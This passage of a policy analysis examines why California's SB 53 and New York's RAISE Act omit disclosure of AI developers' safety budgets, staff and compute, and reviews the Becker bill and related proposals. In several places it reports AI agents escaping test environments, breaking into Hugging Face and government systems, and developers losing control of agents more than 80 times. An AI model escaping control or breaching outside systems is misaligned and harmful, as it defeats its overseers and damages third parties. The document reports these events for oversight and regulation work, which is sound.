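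The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may add to the pressure. METR notes that companies must give auditors all material reasonably necessary for the audit, so an auditor could easily check a promised headcount. That would make the figure more credible to readers but riskier for the company to publish.

The best defense of the current approach is that an enforceable promise is more useful than a figure nobody can check. If a company commits to running a particular test before every release, investigators can ask for the results. If it announces that it spends 15% of its budget on safety, they first have to decide what counts as safety and then reconstruct the accounts. SB 53 follows this logic. Ziosi and colleagues say it is meant to give policymakers better evidence about AI risks while the technology is changing too fast for them to settle on detailed rules, and a poorly defined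 percentage would be weak evidence.

Headcounts may also become less meaningful as AI does more of the safety work. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports METR's testimony to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing. A company could double this monitoring without hiring anyone, and the increase would show up in a compute figure but not in a headcount.

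These objections are strong against a single, loosely defined safety percentage but weaker against narrower figures. The European Code recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before its release. An outside evaluator knows whether it had twenty days or five, so a company would find it hard to exaggerate the number. A company could also promise that number in its framework, which would make it checkable and enforceable. Procedural promises can be hollow too, since a committee can fulfill a promise to review a model by spending ten minutes on it.

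### How California has enforced the law so far

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators, not through the incident reporting rule in California's SB 53. An OES official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

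Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached a similar but more cautious view in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Nobody was hurt, so only the category for models that deceive their developers could apply, and they thought the hardest part of meeting it would be showing that the event had materially increased catastrophic risk. They added that even a mandatory report would have given the state very little information.

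At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her remark shows that a senior lawmaker could not tell from the outside whether companies were complying, but it is not evidence that they were breaking the law.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with "California laws" more broadly. Shopifreaks lists the areas he was watching as consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. SB 53 is not on that list, although a general commitment to enforce state law would include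 it.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. On the cover of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, his lawyers cite two laws:

- The Unfair Competition Law, which starts at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code and bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.
- Section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

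They do not cite SB 53 there. It could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state rely on violations of other statutes. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the case as one about "unfair and unlawful" practices. But the state is seeking penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, which are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million.

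The older law has some advantages for the state. It covers misleading statements about ordinary cybersecurity, so the state's lawyers don't have to prove a connection to catastrophic risk. Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines. The older law's smaller penalty per violation may not matter much if the court counts many violations, since 400 would come to $1 million.

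Much of the complaint concerns the effort behind OpenAI's safety work. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, but that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and says OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. The state has yet to prove these allegations. OpenAI said in August that it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

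To prove the monitoring was inadequate, the state's lawyers would have good reason to ask how many people were watching the tests, what automated systems those people had and who decided on those resources. They may not get answers quickly. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It did acknowledge to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, Xinhua reports.

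OpenAI allowed two outside nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but they had less power than the state. According to Mission Local, they could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. Their report therefore could not show whether OpenAI had put enough people or computing power into watching its own tests.

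## Why did lawmakers leave safety resources out?

Nobody explained on the record why the laws leave out safety resources, because nobody there proposed including them. No main draft of SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act required developers to report these resources, so legislators never had to vote such a requirement down. Any explanation is therefore an inference, though the record makes some much more likely than others.

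### What the record contains

The fullest evidence comes from two analyses of SB 53 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) prepared for hearings in July and September. Both reproduce letters from supporters and opponents, and the September analysis also lists thirteen ways lawmakers had narrowed the bill in response to its opponents. Neither the letters nor the list mentions disclosing safety budgets, staff numbers or compute shares.

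Supporters of SB 53 had other priorities. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and several allies wrote that it would carry out four expert recommendations: published safety protocols, reports on testing, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They stressed that the bill required little beyond what the big companies already did voluntarily.

Anthropic came closest to the subject in its September letter, where it warned that without the law, developers might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". That worry is partly about resources. But the bill Anthropic supported required companies to publish frameworks and summaries of their tests, and a company could keep publishing these while cutting the programs behind them.

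Opponents mentioned resources only as a cost of compliance. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that the bill would make developers spend time and money preparing for hypothetical risks instead of dealing with demonstrable harms.

Newsom's 2024 veto message and Senator Scott Wiener's reply did not discuss safety spending either. Nor did *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener's July 2025 announcement of SB 53's publication requirements. In New York, Governor Hochul's stated objection to the June 2025 bill was that its duties were not specific enough.

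This silence is good but not conclusive evidence. About 50 organizations had registered their support by September, but the committee printed only a few letters, some of them abridged. Much of the bargaining over these bills happened in private. Someone may have suggested a spending disclosure and then dropped it, but the idea does not seem to have reached a draft.

Lawmakers dropped three provisions that involved resources: SB 1047's "other information" clause, the RAISE Act's reporting of training compute costs, and the rule in the July version of SB 53 on disclosing how much time outside assessors had with a model. There is no sign that anyone in either legislature discussed these provisions as ways to learn about a company's safety effort.

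### The design that SB 53 inherited

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The group took no position on any bill, but its recommendations "clearly informed" the drafting of SB 53, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

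The group described its approach as "trust but verify," meaning the state should draw on developers' expertise but make sure outsiders can check their claims.

Bommasani and colleagues based this principle partly on the history of other industries. Tobacco companies told the public that the science on smoking was uncertain while their own research confirmed that it was harmful. ExxonMobil emphasized doubt about global warming while its own researchers predicted it fairly accurately. If the problem is that companies hide what they find, as these did, the obvious remedy is to make them publish their findings and let independent experts examine them. The amount these companies had spent on the research hardly mattered, because they had already done it.

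The group called for more transparency in five areas, and SB 53 took up three of them:

| Area | What the group wanted the public to learn | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | How developers obtain their training data | Nothing, though another California law covers training data |
| Safety practices | The risks, the safeguards and the argument that a model is safe enough | A framework, and summaries of risk assessments |
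| Security practices | How developers protect unreleased model weights | A description in the framework |
| Testing before release | The results, and how much time, access and independence outside testers had | Summaries of the results and of the extent of outside involvement |
| Downstream impact | Where and how much people use the models | Nothing comparable |

The list leaves out the budget, staff and share of compute that developers devote to safety. Its only measure of effort is the time that outside testers get with a model.

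How the group chose these areas helps explain the gap. It looked for subjects on which companies were secretive despite good reasons for openness, and it relied heavily on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators. Companies averaged 31% for transparency about how they reduce risks, for example, and 15% for transparency about their models' impact. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 indicators included inputs such as the hardware used for training and the labor used to prepare data. These were inputs to building a model, so a list of priorities drawn from that index was unlikely to include the cost of making a model safe.

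The 2025 edition also scores companies on whether they disclose how they allocate their compute, which might reveal the share used for safety. It appeared in December 2025, more than two months after Newsom signed SB 53.

Bommasani and colleagues did consider resources in other contexts. They discussed using headcount and training compute to decide which companies a law should cover. They noted that an incident reporting system works well when government agencies have enough staff to review the reports, and that companies must be equipped to notice incidents. They did not take the short further step of asking developers to show that they were equipped.

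The group had some opportunity to do so. Yoshua Bengio, who had joined the 2024 call for a minimum safety budget, was among the experts who reviewed its draft in March 2025. The group also received more than 60 submissions on the draft. Its summary of the feedback mentions requests for more public money for AI research, but none for developers to disclose their safety budgets. The summary does not attribute comments to individuals, so it is unclear whether Bengio raised the subject.

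### A preference for procedures and results

The most directly supported explanation is that the people who designed these laws were thinking about procedures and results. Bommasani and colleagues argued that transparency works best when it is "purposeful, actionable, and outcome-focused". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reasoned similarly in July when it added danger thresholds to the bill. It pointed out that outside experts could check a developer's report by testing the model against the developer's own thresholds. They couldn't check a safety budget this way, because testing a model doesn't reveal how much the company spent on safety.

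The preference for results over inputs was probably not a firm principle. The same committee supported making companies disclose how long outside assessors had with a model, which is an input. Lawmakers were apparently willing to accept an input when someone proposed one. The preference seems to have had its effect earlier, by shaping which ideas reached them.

SB 53 turned existing practice into law, which also made a spending disclosure requirement less likely. Wiener said that the bill would "codify" voluntary agreements by leading developers, and its draft findings noted that companies had already committed to writing safety protocols and releasing the results of risk assessments. Companies did not regularly publish their safety spending, so there was no such practice to codify.

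Developers had made promises about resources, however. OpenAI made its 20% compute pledge in 2023. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to assign sufficient resources to carrying out their safety commitments. In his announcement, Wiener cited the Seoul agreement as one of the things SB 53 would codify. The drafters could have borrowed its language on resources, and no public document explains why they didn't.

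### Was safety work too hard to define?

The same company can report a safety share of 4%, 6% or 8%, depending on what it counts. A legislator who noticed this might well have given up on requiring the figure. Bommasani and colleagues made a related point about the thresholds that decide which companies a law covers. They warned that a rule may stall while people argue over how to measure what it is based on.

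But there is no sign that anyone in California applied this reasoning to safety spending, and lawmakers accepted a lot of vagueness in the frameworks. They could have told each developer to publish what it spends on safety and explain what the figure included. Those figures would have been hard to compare across companies, but the frameworks are hard to compare too.

The lack of a definition therefore does little to explain why nobody drafted such a requirement, though it is a good reason to draft one carefully. If somebody had drafted one, the lack of a definition would probably have mattered more, because the trade groups were already attacking the bill's definition of catastrophic risk as vague.

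### Trade secrets and competition

Protecting confidential information was a prominent concern for industry. Chamber of Progress argued in July that detailed transparency reports would erode a developer's "competitive edge". The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies compared publishing a company's cybersecurity practices in detail to a bank posting the locations of its cameras and the routines of its guards.

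They would surely have objected to spending figures too, with some justification. If a company reported that it spent $150 million on computing for safety research, and that this was 5% of its research computing, rivals could calculate that it spent $3 billion on research computing in total. Reporting only the percentage would reveal much less.

Developers tend to guard this kind of information. Wan and colleagues found that training compute was among the subjects companies were most secretive about in 2025. One developer, AI21 Labs, disclosed its figure in 2024 but not in 2025.

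However, lawmakers could already deal with secrecy through redactions in published documents and confidential filings with the state. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested that companies could give sensitive commercial information to the government at little risk if the government kept it secure. Trade secrecy could therefore explain why developers don't have to publish a figure, but not why they don't have to give the state a confidential one.

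### Industry opposition

Opponents weakened SB 53. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), a San Francisco Public Press article, attributes this to lobbying by the technology industry. The failure of SB 1047 also influenced what Wiener attempted next. Lawfare traces SB 53's success partly to that defeat, and Wiener called SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law.

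Opposition cannot fully explain the omission. The first drafts of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, and the July version of SB 53, were all more demanding than the laws that eventually passed, but none required developers to disclose their safety resources, so lobbyists had no such requirement to remove.

Lobbying probably removed the only measure of effort that had made it into SB 53. In a July letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies asked lawmakers to require only a high-level summary of a developer's evaluations and "the involvement of third-party assessments, if any". By September, lawmakers had replaced the rule about outside assessors' time, access and independence with a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The opponents got almost exactly what they had asked for, although the similar wording doesn't prove that their letter caused the change.

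Opposition may also have made the sponsors cautious about adding anything new. Wiener had already lost one bill to a veto, and trade groups urged Newsom to veto SB 53 as well, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. A demand for financial information would have given those groups another argument. This explanation is plausible, but the record wouldn't show it, so there is no good way to test it.

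### New York's second chance

The final RAISE Act has the same gap because Hochul decided to base it on California's text. That does not explain why the bill New York's legislators passed in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, had no such requirement either.

Copying between states probably made the gap harder to fill. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. Bommasani and colleagues had encouraged states to harmonize their rules so that companies would not face duplicate duties. Once two large states share a text, a legislator who wants to require companies to disclose safety spending has to defend both the requirement and the departure from the shared wording.

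New York's sponsors won some departures from California's law, but they had limited leverage and used it on provisions that were already in their June bill or would help the state with enforcement. The June bill had no safety-spending requirement for them to defend.

### The case for leaving spending out

Leaving out safety resources may have been a good decision, even if nobody made it deliberately. The main argument for it is that spending does not measure safety. Five talented researchers might invent an automatic test that finds more dangerous behavior than fifty people had been finding by hand. If the company then moved most of the fifty to other work, its safety headcount and budget would fall just as its testing improved, and anyone relying on those figures would wrongly conclude that the testing had gotten worse.

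Published figures could also change behavior for the worse. A company that wanted a higher safety share could run large experiments it didn't need. Bommasani and colleagues discuss a similar worry, which some scholars call "transparency washing", that companies and governments pursue disclosure without changing anything important.

They answered that officials should have a concrete plan for using what they learn. It is hard to see how California would have used information about safety budgets, because SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety effort. An official who learned that a company devoted 4% of its computing to safety would have had no standard to judge that figure against.

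Industry and the expert group also both criticized rules based on company size. They argued that a small developer with modest resources could build a very risky model, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. That criticism is in some tension with asking developers to disclose their safety resources. If a company's total resources are a poor guide to how dangerous its models are, its safety resources may be too. The comparison isn't perfect, since safety spending is at least meant to reduce the danger.

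Finally, sponsors could win only so many concessions, and it made sense to spend them on test results before budgets.

These arguments work best against using spending to rank companies. They are less persuasive as reasons for the state to know nothing about it.

### The case for asking

A safety procedure depends on having people to carry it out. For example, two companies might promise, in the same words, that trained staff will review alerts from the software that monitors their AI agents. If each company gets 2,000 alerts a day and one person can properly review 50, a company with 40 reviewers can examine them all, while a company with four can examine only a tenth. The smaller team would presumably start with the most worrying alerts, so it might catch more than a tenth of the serious problems, but it would still miss some that the larger team would find.

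The tobacco and oil histories that shaped SB 53 are also a reason to ask developers what resources they put into safety. Those companies had damaging findings to hide because they had paid for the research. A company that never looks for a danger has no findings to hide, and if the law requires it to summarize what it found, the summary will be short and reassuring. Requiring developers to publish their findings, but not the resources they spent looking, gives them some incentive to look less hard.

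Bommasani and colleagues recognized a version of this problem. They wrote that transparency is limited by how much the developers themselves know, and they considered independent outside assessment "essential" for that reason. California's lawmakers then dropped the audit from SB 53 and let companies decide how much outside assessment to use, so the state must mostly trust what companies report. An auditor who spent weeks inside a company might have noticed that four people were doing the work of 40. Without an auditor, a staffing figure would be a crude substitute, but it would give the state a reason to ask questions.

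Providing such figures should cost companies little. They already track their payrolls and chips, and Bommasani and colleagues made the general point that disclosure is cheaper when a company already has the information. Deciding which work counts as safety would take some effort, but a company that used the same definition every year would reveal a useful trend, even if nobody could compare its figures with its rivals'. A sharp fall would be particularly informative, because it might be the first sign visible to outsiders of the competitive pressure that Anthropic described in its letter.

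A defender of the current laws could reply that, in the example of the two companies, the share of alerts that somebody reviewed is a better figure than the number of staff. It measures how well the procedure works, and the state could require it without asking about staff. This is a good objection where regulators know which procedure to measure, but they often won't, because SB 53 lets each company design and change its own procedures. A headcount is less precise, but the state could ask for it without first knowing how a company's monitoring works. The most useful disclosure would probably give both the number of reviewers and the number of alerts they have to handle.

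## Which proposals would make developers report their safety resources?

On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced a California bill that would make leading AI developers publish how much computing power they use for safety. His Keeping Human Control of AI Act comes closer than any earlier California or New York bill to requiring developers to disclose their safety resources. Press accounts mention only computing power, not budgets or headcount. Most other proposals deal with resources less directly, for example by using a company's research spending to decide whether a law covers the company.

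### The Becker bill

The bill would require developers to report every month on their most advanced models, showing how much computing power went to safety work and how much to advancing capabilities, according to Focal News. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring the bill with two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

The bill's main purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. It would cap the share of computing power that a developer could devote to this, and make developers wait before using a new model internally to train others. Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* describes the aim as making safety keep pace with innovation. The cap may help explain why the bill would require developers to report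 compute figures, since a state can't enforce it without knowing how much computing power a developer used for the restricted work and how much it used in total.

OES would administer the limits, but the two main press accounts, both from the same outlet, describe its role differently. Focal News reports that OES would review and adjust both limits every quarter, which suggests they would apply from the start. The San Francisco Focal's follow-up, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes powers that OES would gain only after findings that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. OES could then limit frontier research, delay the internal use of new models, or require developers to devote a percentage of their computing to reducing risk. Both accounts could be accurate if the bill sets ordinary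 limits and adds stronger powers for emergencies.

The power to require a percentage would go well beyond disclosure, because it would turn a reported figure into a legal minimum.

Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but he did not name them. Neither article covers how the state would measure speed, the size of the cap, or the bill's definition of safety work. SB 53 covers developers based on training compute and revenue, which wouldn't identify the fastest ones. If the list changed often, a company that ranked fifth in one quarter and sixth in the next might stop reporting just as its safety share fell. The state could avoid this by requiring companies to keep reporting for a year or two after leaving the list.

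In the earlier example, a company halves its safety team of 120 and gives the freed computing power to product teams. The Becker bill would add to SB 53 by requiring the company to disclose that transfer in its next monthly report, whatever its framework promised. The report would not cover the loss of 60 people, so if the remaining safety staff had kept the computing power, it would show no change.

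Frequent reports would be useful even if monthly figures are erratic, as developers could object, because readers can average them. A developer might use 8 million chip-hours on safety tests in May, just before releasing a model, and only 1 million in June. Anyone who saw the June figure alone would think the company had lost interest in safety. Anthropic's voluntary estimate covered a single week, so outsiders can't tell whether that week was typical.

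Monthly figures might also help competitors. If capabilities work jumped from 50% to 70% of a company's computing, rivals could guess that it had started to train a major new model. The state could reduce this problem by collecting the figures immediately and letting companies publish them a few months later, but the public would then also learn later about any cut in safety resources.

### What led to the bill

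The bill followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the debate intensified that month. A researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about existential risk, the company's chief executive called on the industry to slow down, and developers disclosed that their agents had breached outside systems, including government websites. In Congress, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

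California already had new legislation on outside checks. By mid-September, Newsom had signed bills on independent audits, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. Two of the new laws matter here:

- SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a system for certifying independent verification organizations, which assess AI models for safety and risk.
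- AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

On 18 September, Newsom issued an order to speed up both laws. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedures for verification organizations, and until 1 December 2027 to meet the first requirements of the auditor law. It also told the agency to advise, within two months, on whether at least four further changes were feasible and likely to work:

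- Large frontier developers would have to host verification organizations in their laboratories for periodic audits.
- Outsiders would verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file.
- Frontier models would need a "kill switch" that outsiders regularly tested.
- The definition of a critical safety incident would cover more cases in which a developer loses control of a model.

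None of these changes would require a developer to report its safety resources. An organization working inside a laboratory would probably notice if the safety team was overstretched, but the public might never hear about it. Confidentiality rules could also prevent disclosure. A 2025 version of AB 1405, as summarized by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the situations in which an auditor could share a client's information, such as professional consultation, peer review and disclosures permitted by state or federal law. The same version barred auditing firms from preventing their employees from reporting concerns to the attorney general.

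The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California's announcement summarizing the report, lists three main recommendations. The state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of a model's development. It should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It should also have the power to cap recursive self-improvement.

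The executive order had not specifically asked about a cap. The announcement also mentions "transparency into automated AI R&D" (research that AI systems do themselves), but none of its three main recommendations mentions safety budgets, staff or computing. Becker's bill would write a version of the cap into law and add the comparison between safety and capabilities.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, will decide whether to sign it. He has promised to move quickly on AI safety legislation once in office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Bonta's support may also help. He told reporters on 7 December that his office was monitoring compliance with SB 53, a law its earlier public statements about AI enforcement had not specifically mentioned.

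KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that lawmakers introduced a competing package on the same day as Becker's bill. It would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans. The San Francisco Focal attributes the moratorium to McNerney. A moratorium is in effect a cap of zero, so the state could enforce it without knowing a developer's total computing or how much of it went to safety. The state would still have to decide what counts as self-improvement. Few people would want to ban an engineer from asking an AI model to fix one bug in the training code, even though the engineer would be using AI to build its successor.

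Finding enough qualified evaluators may be difficult. In 2025, lawmakers wanted to delay SB 53's audits until 2030 because the auditing industry was small. If the Becker bill passed in 2027 and followed the usual timetable, it would take effect in January 2028, a month after the deadline for the auditor law. But the evaluators would have only five companies to check, and verifying a record of computing use is a narrower task than auditing a whole safety plan. Becker said the cost of the evaluations was still being worked out.

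### How one month of computing can produce several safety shares

Even a perfectly verified report would depend on what the bill counts as safety. Suppose a developer uses 100 million chip-hours in a month and its internal ledger looks like this:

| Activity | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 40 |
| Training runs and experiments to make models more capable | 37 |
| AI agents that write and test code for the next model | 10 |
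| Training a model to follow instructions more reliably | 4 |
| Monitoring customers' use for signs of misuse | 3 |
| Training a model to refuse harmful requests | 2 |
| AI agents that search for flaws in a model's safeguards | 2 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| Research on detecting deception by models | 1 |

The last three lines are clearly safety work, and they add up to 4 million chip-hours. The lines above them are more debatable, and they can more than triple the result:

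| What counts as safety | Chip-hours (millions) | Share of all computing | Share if serving customers is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and safety research only | 4 | 4% | 6.7% |
| Also training in refusals | 6 | 6% | 10% |
| Also monitoring for misuse | 9 | 9% | 15% |
| Also training to follow instructions | 13 | 13% | 21.7% |

The company could truthfully report 4% or almost 22% for the same month. If they could choose, most developers would presumably report a figure near the bottom right of the table.

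### Does training a model to refuse count as safety?

The most useful guidance comes from *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), although it addresses a different problem. The paper considers how developers should add up cost and compute under laws that apply only above a threshold, such as SB 1047. One of its seven principles would let developers leave out any activity that they undertake only to reduce risks to society and that does not also make the model more capable, so that a company isn't punished for its safety work by being pushed over the threshold.

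Their examples of exempt activities are filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data, testing for national security risks, and fine-tuning models to refuse criminal requests. This approach would count refusal training as safety, whereas SB 53 counts it toward the compute threshold.

Some refusal training can reasonably be called product work. A bank or a school is unlikely to buy a chatbot that explains how to make explosives, so refusals help sell the model. Many refusals also protect the company's reputation more than the public, as when a model declines to write a cruel joke about a celebrity. And developers usually want to teach a model to stop refusing harmless requests, which makes it more useful.

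The word "only" in the principle makes this dispute hard to settle, because a company nearly always has a commercial reason to make its product safer. A law could instead define safety training by its effects. Evaluators would measure the model's abilities before and after the training, and count it as safety if the abilities had not improved. This is much easier to check than a company's intentions. It would exclude some valuable safety work that happens to improve the model, but that may be acceptable because developers couldn't easily inflate the resulting figure.

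Developers would also have to decide how to count training runs that serve both safety and other purposes. The developer in the example might teach its model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests in a single run of 6 million chip-hours. If a third of the training examples concern refusals, it could assign 2 million chip-hours to safety. But refusals tend to be short, so those examples might use only a tenth of the run's computing, or 600,000 chip-hours. Counting that way would lower the company's safety share from 6% of all computing to 4.6%. Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical, if the developer documents its method.

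### Why the total matters too

A developer can also raise its safety share by shrinking the total. Suppose 12 million of the 37 million chip-hours in the second line of the ledger went to training runs that failed. If the company left out those hours and the computing that serves customers, the safety share, counting refusal training, would rise from 10% to 12.5%.

Casper and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a developer reporting a narrow total. DeepSeek said its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop, but this excluded the cost of R1, a stronger model that it used to train V3. They also criticize the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for recommending that developers leave abandoned branches of a project out of their compute totals. Their first principle is to count all the computing that a developer uses for a project, including work that did not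 contribute directly to the final model.

A developer would want a small total when it calculates its safety share, but the cap in the Becker bill would make it want a large total when it calculates its share for recursive self-improvement. In the ledger, the agents that write code for the next model use 10% of all computing, or 16.7% if serving customers is left out. With a cap of 12%, the company would comply if the total included serving customers and break the law if it didn't. The simplest solution would be to require developers to use the same total for both shares.

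Even then, a cap on automated research's share of computing may do little to slow a growing company. A developer that doubled the computing it used to serve customers could increase its automated research from 10 million chip-hours to 17 million and stay under a 12% cap. OES could lower the cap at its quarterly review if the published reports showed what had happened.

A company close to the cap would have another reason to stretch its definition of safety, because relabeling some of its code-writing agents as safety researchers would lower its self-improvement share and raise its safety share.

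### Publishing the ledger instead of a percentage

Requiring developers to publish a full breakdown of their figures would avoid many of these problems. Casper and colleagues want developers to produce an itemized report that explains their estimates and exemptions in enough detail for an auditor to check. They proposed this for thresholds, but it suits safety disclosure even better. A reader who considers refusal training product work could subtract its 2 million chip-hours from the company's figure.

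An evaluator could check such a ledger by first verifying the total from chip logs, which should be fairly easy, and then verifying the categories, which would take more judgment. The evaluator might pick fifty jobs that the company labeled as safety research, read the code and ask the researchers what the work was for. If ten of the jobs turned out to be ordinary product experiments, the evaluator could make the company reclassify its records and check a larger sample.

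Developers would probably object that an itemized ledger reveals more about their plans than a single percentage. This is true, but the categories could be broad, and the published version could give shares instead of chip-hours. The full version could go to the evaluator or OES.

A report of computing use would still miss work that people do. A company that paid outside biologists $20 million to look for dangerous behavior in its model might add almost nothing to its safety compute. Casper and colleagues similarly recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, because machine-generated data is cheap but uses a lot of computing, while data that people produce is expensive but uses none. Even an itemized report based on their proposal would miss some human work, because their definition of development excludes human labor. A disclosure law would have to ask for headcount or salaries separately.

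They also suggest updating accounting standards every three or six months as the technology changes. This makes sense for a threshold but would be awkward for a disclosure, because a new definition can raise or lower a company's safety share even if its behavior hasn't changed. Developers could recalculate about a year of past figures whenever the definition changed.

### Requiring a minimum share

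Some proposals would make developers devote a minimum amount of computing to safety. The Becker bill would let OES require this, according to The San Francisco Focal. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, a research group, has proposed minimum shares of computing for customers and for "transparent safety research", as well as limits on the model that developers use for research and a monthly ceiling on risk.

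A minimum would make definitions even more important. If OES required the developer in the ledger to devote 10% of all its computing to safety, it would already comply under the broadest definition. Under the narrowest, it would have to devote another 6 million chip-hours to safety, which it could take from the 40 million it uses to serve customers or the 37 million it uses to make models more capable.

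Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled where developers should get the computing for safety research. In his model, taking it from customers does not delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research does, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. The right choice depends on how much customers will gain once the period of rapid development ends. If they will gain a lot, delay does more harm, so the computing should come from customers. If they will gain less, some of it should also come from capability research.

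In the model, moving computing from customers to safety, mostly early on, reduces a starting 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, and a starting 25% chance to 14%. These figures aren't forecasts, because Gan assumed the starting risks and nobody knows how much risk an extra chip-hour of safety research removes. Still, the model is a good reason for a disclosure to include the computing that serves customers. A report that compared only safety with capabilities would show that the safety share had risen, but not whether the added computing came from customers or from capability research.

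Regulators would have to choose a fixed minimum before they knew which safety research would work. But Gan found that committing early to a constant share does little harm in his model, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. That exception is a reason to define safety research strictly, because a minimum share might speed up AI development if companies could count research that makes their models more powerful.

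### Bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress have put forward. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a California reporting requirement could continue alongside them.

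| Bill | Main approach | What it could reveal about safety resources |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | The least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards | Little, unless the regulator asked |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | The regulator could ask how thoroughly a company had tested the model |
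| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and the government can limit how fast capabilities grow | Evaluators could see who does the safety work and what computing they get |

The right-hand column is an inference from how each system would work. None of the features in the middle column would by itself make a developer report its safety budget, headcount or computing.

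Supporters of these bills could argue that the bills don't need to require developers to report their safety resources. If the government tests a model itself and can refuse to approve it, the developer's own effort matters less, just as a driving examiner doesn't ask how many lessons a candidate has taken. This argument is fair for risks that a test can find before release, but weaker for risks that arise when a company uses an unreleased model to do its research, and for safety work that will only matter for later models.

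Evaluators working inside a company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, could cover some of these risks. They could judge whether a safety team was too small more accurately than someone reading its headcount in a public report. But most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, and outside researchers and investors would depend on what the evaluators were allowed to publish.

The Trump administration may get similar information sooner. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor might well examine staffing, but the hiring requirement does not itself require anyone to publish the findings.

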